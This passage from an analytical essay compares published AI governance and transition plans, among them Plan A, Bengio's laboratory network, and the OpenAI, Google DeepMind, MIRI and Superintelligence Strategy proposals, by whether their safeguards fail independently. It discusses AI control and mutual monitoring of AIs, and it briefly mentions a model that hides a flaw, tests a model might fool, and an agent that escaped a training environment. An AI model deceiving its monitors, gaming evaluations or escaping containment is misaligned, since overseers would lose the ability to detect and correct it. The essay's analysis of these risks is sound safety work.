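LawZero, with its promised money from Canada and Germany, is the closest thing to such a laboratory so far. But one laboratory can't provide the balance of power Bengio described. LawZero has also published its main safety argument, whereas the 2023 proposal favored secrecy. Nine countries and the European Union started a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, but those are mostly government bodies that test companies' models and don't build defensive AI. The rest of Bengio's network, including the umbrella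 organization, apparently doesn't exist yet.

### How Plan A would work

Plan A is a year-by-year story. Companies are on course to build superintelligence, AI that is smarter than people in every way, in 2030, but the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, and Ryan Greenblatt, who helped METR investigate OpenAI's agents. In its announcement, the AI Futures Project called the plan "the least bad plan we currently know of". The group gives it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of Kokotajlo's interview. Even if it did happen, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

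**Control of chips.** The two governments would decide who gets new AI chips, find the existing ones and move them to data centers that the other side can inspect. Each country would still regulate its own companies. Monitoring equipment would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of a new data center. Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the plan, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the authors expect the governments to find 98.5% of existing chips. They calculate that a secret project with the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI.

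That estimate may be optimistic. Koopmanschap and Barten counted roughly 20 million leading chips, 1.5% of which would be about 300,000, but they expected around a million to stay unaccounted for. Governments might close the gap by demanding sales records that outsiders can't see. If they didn't close it, a secret project could have three times as much computing as the plan assumes, and might need much less than a decade.

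**Published research.** Companies would publish nearly all their AI research, including code, training methods and experiments, but not model weights or customers' conversations. They would train models in research data centers, then move the weights to other secure data centers that serve customers. To prevent theft, the research centers could send out only about one megabyte of data per second, all of which would be copied to a public database. At that speed, a thief would need nearly four months to extract a 10-terabyte model. Anyone could pay to run experiments on the newest models.

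**Many companies and one ceiling.** Dozens of companies could catch up by using the published methods while the leaders slowed down. The two governments would set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it in both countries at the same time. In the mid-2030s they would pause at the level of the best human experts and put those AIs to work on alignment. Safety during the pause would depend mainly on keeping the AIs locked in data centers, with AIs from other companies and countries monitoring them.

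**Mutual destruction of computing.** Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that if the agreement collapsed after years of building, a new race could start with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power, and would be even faster. Each side would therefore be able to destroy the data centers the other had built since the agreement, either through remote kill switches or because the data centers stood within its reach. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* describes Chinese data centers in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. If computing power had grown ten- to a hundredfold, destroying those data centers would eliminate 90–99% of it.

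### The seven questions

| Question | Bengio's network | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| **Recognizes shared causes of failure?** | Yes, it is the main aim | Partly; it prepares for the agreement's collapse |
| **Several jurisdictions?** | Yes, several democracies | Yes, but two governments dominate |
| **Different types of institution?** | Partly; the laboratories are all nonprofits | Yes: companies, regulators and outside researchers |
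| **Different funders?** | Several governments | Many companies, all in the AI business |
| **Different technical approaches?** | Encouraged, but laboratories share results | Allowed, but companies can copy one another |
| **Automatic triggers?** | No | No; governments decide whether to destroy data centers |
| **Separate staff and infrastructure?** | Separate staff, perhaps pooled computing | Separate companies on shared, jointly monitored research sites |

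Both plans divide control among many owners, but they do less well at keeping those owners independent of one another. For example, a shared research site makes inspection cheaper, but if someone tampered with the site's monitoring equipment, inspectors could lose sight of several companies at once.

### Public methods and similar AI

Regulators, auditors and reporters now rely heavily on what a few companies choose to reveal, which weakens many current safeguards. Under Plan A, they could examine the research themselves. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, a METR employee contrasts this access with METR's work on a recent report on risks at AI companies. METR had to justify in advance each piece of information it wanted to publish. It couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training in detail, and for months only a few METR staff could discuss the answers. When more people joined the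 discussion, they raised many new considerations.

The same employee calls full publication "a very tall order". Companies would lose extremely valuable secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. Secret projects would also benefit: the authors roughly estimate that 67% of progress in algorithms would leak to them under full publication, compared with 47% if auditors released only edited reports and 14% if researchers couldn't leave the site. The authors accept the leaks because they fear bad regulation more than secret projects. Bengio worries more about what an attacker could learn and reaches the opposite conclusion.

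Publication could also make the companies' AIs more likely to fail together. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, by the plan's authors, agrees that publication would remove much of the commercial incentive to invent new algorithms, and counts this as an advantage because it would slow progress. But companies would also have less reason to try different approaches. Krier, who works at an AI company, accuses the AI safety field of having a monoculture and the plan of central planning. The authors reply that regulators would ban only the most dangerous practices and wouldn't impose one alignment method. This answers the charge of central planning well, but it doesn't show that companies would choose different methods. Students in the Knight-Leveson experiment wrote their programs independently and still made some of the same mistakes.

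The plan needs those differences because AIs from different companies are supposed to monitor one another. If the errors of 36 companies' models were as strongly correlated as those of Kohli's nine judges, the 36 would provide about as much information as 2.5 independent monitors.

Publication could still be worth it if outside scrutiny made each company's AI much safer. Suppose three companies' AIs each have a 10% chance of being dangerously misaligned, and a tenth of that risk comes from causes common to all three. The chance that all three are misaligned is then about 1.07%. If scrutiny halved each company's risk to 5%, but copying raised the shared part to 40% of that risk, the chance would rise to about 2%. With each company's risk halved, publication would lower the chance that all three are misaligned only if the shared part stayed below about a fifth.

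Thousands of people would be looking for shared flaws, which might well reduce them, but everyone could miss a flaw that a model actively hides. Regulators could reserve some computing for companies that use an unusual method, although this would reduce efficiency somewhat. In the discussion below the reply to Krier, a co-author also wrote that full publication isn't essential to the plan. A less open version would leak less and might preserve more variety, but outsiders would again depend on what auditors were allowed to tell them.

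### One agreement beneath the other safeguards

Kokotajlo says that slowing down and publishing research would naturally let other companies and countries catch up. Both measures depend on the agreement, so most of Plan A's safeguards would fail if it collapsed. If either government withdrew, inspections, publication and the ceiling could all end within weeks, no matter how many companies there were.

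Alexander thinks the biggest risk of going too slowly is that the agreement will collapse. The New START nuclear treaty ran into trouble over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years before the United States left. If Plan A's agreement had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 57% chance of lasting from 2029 to 2040. This is one reason Plan A doesn't propose a much longer delay.

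The threat to destroy data centers is meant to discourage a government from leaving, but Friedman objects that it could make a crisis worse. A country that expected to lose its data centers might seize or sabotage the other side's first, and either side might act on a false alarm. Nuclear deterrence depends partly on weapons that can survive an attack, whereas these data centers would be vulnerable by design. Friedman also objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than countries with interests of their own.

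Other critics point out that radar can detect a missile launch, but experts may disagree about whether an AI project is dangerous. The plan has no settled procedure for resolving such a dispute before someone destroys a data center. If each government had a 1% chance per year of acting by mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake between 2029 and 2040 would be about 20%.

The threat would also become less credible as AI became more dangerous. In the story, only 8% of Americans have paid jobs by 2036 or 2037, and a dividend funded by limits on computing supports the population. A president who destroyed China's new data centers would expect to lose America's too, along with much of the dividend, and so would have more reason to hesitate.

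The authors say they debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better mechanism. They think even a loose arrangement would improve on the current race. They may be right, but a government is unlikely to accept such a threat to its economy without knowing how it could settle a disagreement. Smaller penalties, such as shutting down one data center for a week, would be easier to use and to reverse.

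Krier's strongest objection is that the plan would give governments tools for repression. Its monitoring is meant much more to catch countries that break the agreement than to stop a government from abusing its own citizens. The authors answer that the US government can already inspect data centers and block the release of models, and that publication would let the public and other countries see what it was doing. This answer is convincing for research but less so for customers' conversations. The plan would let only models behind the frontier run without keeping any records. A government that gained access to the records of other models could identify whistleblowers and reporters' sources, so abuse of the monitoring could disable other safeguards.

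### Alarms that officials explain away

Even if the agreement survived and the monitoring worked, officials could ignore what it showed. Plan A's own examples of how it could fail include regulators who defer too much to companies, leaders who approve a weak safety argument because they want it to be right, and a leader who pushes ahead and dares the rest of the world to respond. In each case the evidence is available, but the people who have to act on it persuade themselves not to. Anthropic showed how easily this can happen when it announced that it had crossed its own threshold for AI-accelerated research without halting anything.

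The authors reply that publication makes such excuses harder to sustain. Outside scientists could challenge a bad safety argument, and competitors would have the expertise and incentive to expose it. Chinese and American officials also have little reason to defer to each other's companies. This is a source of independence that most national regulators lack.

Requiring both governments to agree would help least when they wanted the same thing. Suppose each would wrongly approve a dangerous increase in the ceiling 20% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, both would approve it 4% of the time. If half of each government's mistakes came from a shared desire for growth, both would approve it 11% of the time. In Plan A's story, economies roughly double every year and voters receive large payments from AI, so that desire would be strong in both countries. Outside critics could object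 but couldn't stop the increase.

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. The plan would then depend less on the agreement, because domestic laws could stay in force if the agreement collapsed or never happened. Kokotajlo's proposed early steps include tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and limiting the share of computing that companies use for research, for example to 20%. American companies would object that they were slowing down alone. Kokotajlo replies that Chinese developers rely heavily on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. This argument is plausible while China is behind, but it would fail if Chinese developers caught up.

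## What other published plans say about independence

Bengio's network and Plan A are mainly about who should control advanced AI. Other transition plans start from narrower questions, such as how a company can release its next model or how a country can stop a rival. Most of them use several safeguards, but few specify how to prevent the failure of one from causing the others to fail.

### Plans that mention layers

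OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes a set of safeguards typical of AI companies. OpenAI trains its models to follow safety values, handle conflicting instructions, stay reliable under uncertainty and resist manipulation. After release, it adds monitoring, information security and intelligence from public sources. It writes that "all of them would need to fail" for an incident to occur. This is true of any parallel layers, whether or not they fail independently. OpenAI doesn't claim that its layers do, or discuss what could make them fail together. It cites aerospace and nuclear power as models but adopts only their use of layers, whereas Airbus also had different teams develop its two types of flight computer from different specifications.

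OpenAI uses its own models in several of these layers. It has used GPT-4 to help write content policies and make moderation decisions, and o1, a reasoning model, to help improve o1's own alignment. A blind spot shared by these models could weaken both training and moderation.

A sudden jump in capability could disable most of the safeguards at once, because the training methods, tests and monitors that suited the previous model could all be out of date. OpenAI assumes that progress is continuous, so it can learn from each system how to make the next one safe. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, replies that several abrupt changes have already happened and that more are coming.

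OpenAI's newer proposal, *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and these would apply to its competitors too. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, and argues that without shared rules such caution leaves a company behind. Shared limits could help, since several companies' own policies now loosen when rivals are less careful. But OpenAI hasn't proposed where to set the first limit, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

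OpenAI would measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing the next word from eight equally likely ones, so a lower score is better. A tester with access to the model could calculate the score, so it is harder to dispute than a company's judgment. But fine-tuning and longer reasoning can make a model more capable without improving its perplexity. If every company relied on perplexity alone, all their limits would fail to detect the same danger.

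Dickens (2026), in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, thinks Google DeepMind's safety plan of April 2025 is the best from a leading AI company and quotes its "two lines of defense". The first aims to train the model not to pursue harmful goals. The second, an approach known as AI control, limits the damage the model could do if that training failed. The second line therefore has to work when the first has failed. This requirement is more specific than anything in OpenAI's list, but it doesn't make the two failures independent.

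Both lines depend on Google noticing dangerous abilities in time. Dickens points out that Google plans to add stricter measures as models become more capable, and that it explicitly assumes progress will not be discontinuous. A sudden jump in capability could also defeat this plan, because Google might still be using the controls it chose for a weaker model.

### Threats of sabotage and a possible substitute

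In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) combine three policies for governments: deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. They call the combination "robust", which is a weaker claim than independence. Under deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI by disrupting its training runs or even attacking its data centers. Nonproliferation would keep dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking chips, protecting model weights and having companies block misuse. Competitiveness includes making advanced chips at home so that a crisis over Taiwan would not cut off the supply.

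These policies mostly address different threats, so one can't replace another. Within nonproliferation, though, chip controls partly back up protection against theft, because a group that steals a model still needs chips to run it. If each fails 10% of the time, independently, the group can steal and run a model 1% of the time. But the group could also misuse a company's own service, and if the filters there fail 10% of the time, at least one route is open about 11% of the time. If a developer published the weights of a dangerous model, the group could bypass both the filters and the protection against theft.

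Much cheaper training would weaken both sabotage by rivals and chip tracking as safeguards. Rivals can't sabotage a project they can't find, and tracking large numbers of chips matters less if a few hundred are enough for training.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, calls deterrence the linchpin of the strategy but doubts that the threat is credible. Without using nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious threshold for attacking. Like Friedman on Plan A, Mazarr also objects that nuclear deterrence depended on weapons that could survive a first strike.

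Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, combines promises not to attack, better intelligence, continued investment in AI and a society that can absorb many smaller shocks. Governments would disperse, hide and defend data centers so that one attack couldn't destroy them all. Dispersing them is a concrete form of separation, though Mazarr doesn't claim that the four elements fail independently. He assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly. If one country made a sudden leap, its rival might no longer trust its promises or be able to match its AI, and defenses built for smaller shocks might not hold.

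### Plans that specify separation

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a worldwide halt, possibly for decades. The institute has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times that limit. Runs above 10²² would need approval and monitoring. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to be at a monitored site, and governments would restrict research into better algorithms.

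The limit on clusters backs up the limit on training. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of capacity perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so they would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. The hidden cluster of 5,000 in the earlier verification example would take only six days, so inspectors would have to find such a cluster before the training began.

The research restrictions have no such backup. If algorithms improved threefold a year, then after three years a training run at the limit would achieve as much as one 27 times larger would today, so the computing limits work only if the research restrictions also work. Some of that research needs few chips, which makes it much harder to detect than a data center.

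The strongest separation in this plan is between American and Chinese inspectors. The United States and China would each verify compliance for themselves, using intelligence, inspections, whistleblowers, supply-chain records and measurements of electricity use. If someone deceived or bribed one country's inspectors, the other's could still find the violation. Scher and colleagues call these efforts independent. Each country would run its own, but both would look mainly for chips, so a training method that needed few specialized chips could evade both.

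A break between the United States and China would disable most of the agreement. So would a joint decision to relax it, because the two governments would be the first members of the council in charge. Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say in changing the agreement, so that it can adapt quickly. That would make it easier to lower limits that proved too high, but also easier to raise them.

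Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers how to make a single US government project safer, without taking a position on whether the government should start one. The design has seven features:

1. protected channels for reporting danger
2. rules for pausing
3. a board with binding authority
4. internal auditors and separate risk monitors
5. a division that follows other countries' progress and prepares for diplomatic crises
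6. work on technology to verify international agreements
7. limits on using AI to speed up the research

The people who estimate the project's risks would be separate from those who manage them. Technical staff would report dangerous abilities to the leadership, the auditors and the risk monitors, so no single manager could suppress the information. Each line of alignment research would have its own team, because nobody knows which will succeed. But the teams would meet regularly and could merge around a promising method, which would remove the alternatives just as everyone became confident in that method.

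The project's reports would also be due automatically at regular intervals, after each set increase in effective computing power, and whenever a model showed an ability on a fixed list. The first two triggers don't rely on anyone noticing a danger, but all three rely on tests that a model might fool.

Hastings-Woodhouse notes that some of the features depend on one another. They are also all part of one government. If the board, the auditors and the risk monitors each independently missed a dangerous decision 20% of the time, all three would miss it 0.8% of the time. Adding a 5% chance that a president determined to win a race overrides them would raise the chance that the decision goes ahead to about 5.8%. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the board legal authority, which would make an override harder, but a president and Congress who both feared losing to China could remove that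 authority together.

### The seven questions again

The table compares these plans with Bengio's network and Plan A. "Yes" means a plan includes the feature, whether or not the feature would work.

| Plan | Recognizes shared causes? | Several jurisdictions? | Different institutions? | Different funders? | Different technical approaches? | Automatic triggers? | Separate staff and infrastructure? |
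|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio's network | yes | yes | partly | yes | partly | no | partly |
| Plan A | partly | yes | yes | partly | partly | no | partly |
| OpenAI's safety principles | not addressed | partly | partly | not addressed | yes | partly | not addressed |
| OpenAI's shared limits | partly | unclear | not addressed | not addressed | no | partly | not addressed |
| Google DeepMind's plan | partly | no | no | no | yes | partly | unclear |
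| Superintelligence Strategy | partly | yes | partly | yes | yes | partly | yes |
| Resilient Equilibrium | partly | yes | not addressed | not addressed | yes | not addressed | partly |
| Worldwide halt | partly | yes | partly | partly | yes | partly | yes |
| Centralized US project | partly | no | partly | no | yes | partly | partly |

Using different technical approaches is the most common feature, probably because engineers can arrange it without anyone's permission. Separate funding gets the least attention. Bengio chose several governments partly to keep any one of them from misusing the AI, while *Superintelligence Strategy* has separate funders only because its governments are rivals. That rivalry also explains most of its other "yes" ratings, so the score is a poor guide to safety, since governments that threaten each other's data centers are separate but could start a war.

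### The case for fewer developers

Some critics think that spreading AI development among more companies and countries is a mistake. In *The Three Filters*, Amadori argues that superintelligence would give its owner such an advantage that every developer is under extreme pressure to cut corners. Each additional shortcut always helps a developer in the race but rarely makes the difference between safety and catastrophe. The least careful developer sets the pace, so better safety methods can't solve the problem while the race continues.

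As with Bengio's laboratories, more developers means more chances for a disaster. Suppose ten developers each consider building a model that is too dangerous, and each wrongly decides to go ahead 5% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, at least one goes ahead 40% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the figure is only 5%. Independent errors therefore increase the danger from a group of developers, even though they strengthen a group of safeguards.

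A single project or a halt is also easier to police than many licensed developers. Under the proposed halt, any large cluster outside a monitored site is a violation, whatever its owner is training. With many licensed developers, someone has to judge each one's work. Amodei (2026) proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to place outside evaluators inside every leading company, and calls this the key to verifying any promise to slow down. At ten evaluators per company, the 36 companies in the Plan A example would need 360, and there may not be that many qualified people.

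A halt by only the most careful countries would not be enough. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

### Concentrated power and concentrated mistakes

Having one developer creates a different danger, which Amadori also takes seriously, because whoever controlled a perfectly obedient superintelligence could rule permanently. Amadori expects a government to take over any leading company before it gets that far and to treat the project as a national security emergency, with weaker democratic oversight than usual. Amadori therefore wants countries to stop or slow development together, rather than trusting a "responsible" developer to win the race.

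A lone project could also make a mistake that nobody else could correct, which is why Bengio wants several laboratories. A worldwide rule carries a similar risk. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much computing it takes to produce dangerous AI, and they choose a low limit partly for that reason, but if the limit were still too high, it would be too high in every country.

OpenAI says it supports spreading power. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) writes that either a few companies will control superintelligence or people will hold power in a decentralized way, and he prefers the second. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* adds that a world in which any individual could easily harm thousands would also get the balance wrong. But OpenAI mostly proposes to spread access to AI, and it would still train the models and could still change them. If a billion people use the same model,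 they are all exposed to any hidden flaw in it.

Both sides have a point, because the number of developers and the number of safeguards are separate choices. Suppose a developer wrongly decides to build a dangerous model 5% of the time, and two outside bodies can each veto the decision but each miss the danger 20% of the time. If all the errors are independent, one developer checked by both bodies builds the dangerous model 0.2% of the time (0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2). With ten unchecked developers, the chance that at least one builds it is 40%. In theory, then, the best arrangement has few organizations that can build the most dangerous AI and many that can stop them.

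That arrangement would be very hard to set up. The bodies with a veto would have to be outside the government that ran the project, whereas Hastings-Woodhouse's board is inside it. Other countries would have to give up their own projects in exchange for a veto, and trust the host to obey it. Each body with a veto would also sometimes halt the project needlessly, which the host might use as an excuse to ignore the next veto.

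### Preparing for several futures

A government could prepare both to spread AI and to centralize it, instead of choosing between them now. Dickens contrasts depth-first plans, in which every step relies on the last, with breadth-first plans, in which a second action still works if the first one's assumption is false. The steps are therefore in series in a depth-first plan and in parallel in a breadth-first one.

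Dickens counts eight conditions in Google's plan and argues that the plan fails if any one of them does. If each independently had a 90% chance of holding, all eight would hold 43% of the time. But some of them are correlated. For instance, if progress comes without sudden jumps, Google is also more likely to have time to respond to each advance. Such correlations make it more likely that all eight hold, so the chance could be well above 43%, though never above 90%. Dickens also concedes that Google's two lines of defense give the plan some breadth.

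The broadest plan Dickens found is a 2025 report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, who also worked on the proposed halt. They examine what would have to go right in each of four futures: an international halt, a US national project, light regulation much like today's, and mutual threats of sabotage. They prefer the halt, which, as Dickens reads their report, depends on the fewest conditions and can succeed in several ways.

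Plans can still share weaknesses when they are combined. OpenAI, Google and Mazarr all assume fairly gradual progress, so a society that adopted all three plans would still be badly exposed to a sudden jump. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the halt and Plan A all depend on knowing where the chips are. Chip tracking is therefore a good early investment because it would be useful in several futures, but much cheaper training would damage all three plans.

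Some plans would also undermine each other. If a government hid and dispersed its data centers, as Mazarr suggests, they would be harder to attack but also harder to inspect under a treaty. An American crash program to build superintelligence would give China less reason to believe an American offer to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse's project deals with this better than most. It would develop verification technology and prepare for negotiations from the start, so that the government could abandon the race if alignment proved too hard.

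AI companies have published much less about what they would do if their main plan failed. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that most of their leaders reject letting AIs take charge but have no workable alternative other than not building superintelligence. Boaz Barak, a researcher Mowshowitz discusses, hopes that well-behaved AIs can monitor the others and keep them below a dangerous level. That would require a cap on the speed of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set one. Handing more work to AI could also undo the separation in any of these plans if auditors, regulators and companies all relied on the same model.

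Dickens wants laws that require companies to plan for every item on a list of possible futures, including faster and slower progress. This would expose companies that had only one plan. But the list would be another shared specification, so every company could miss whatever the list left out. Regulators could reduce that risk by requiring each company to add scenarios of its own.
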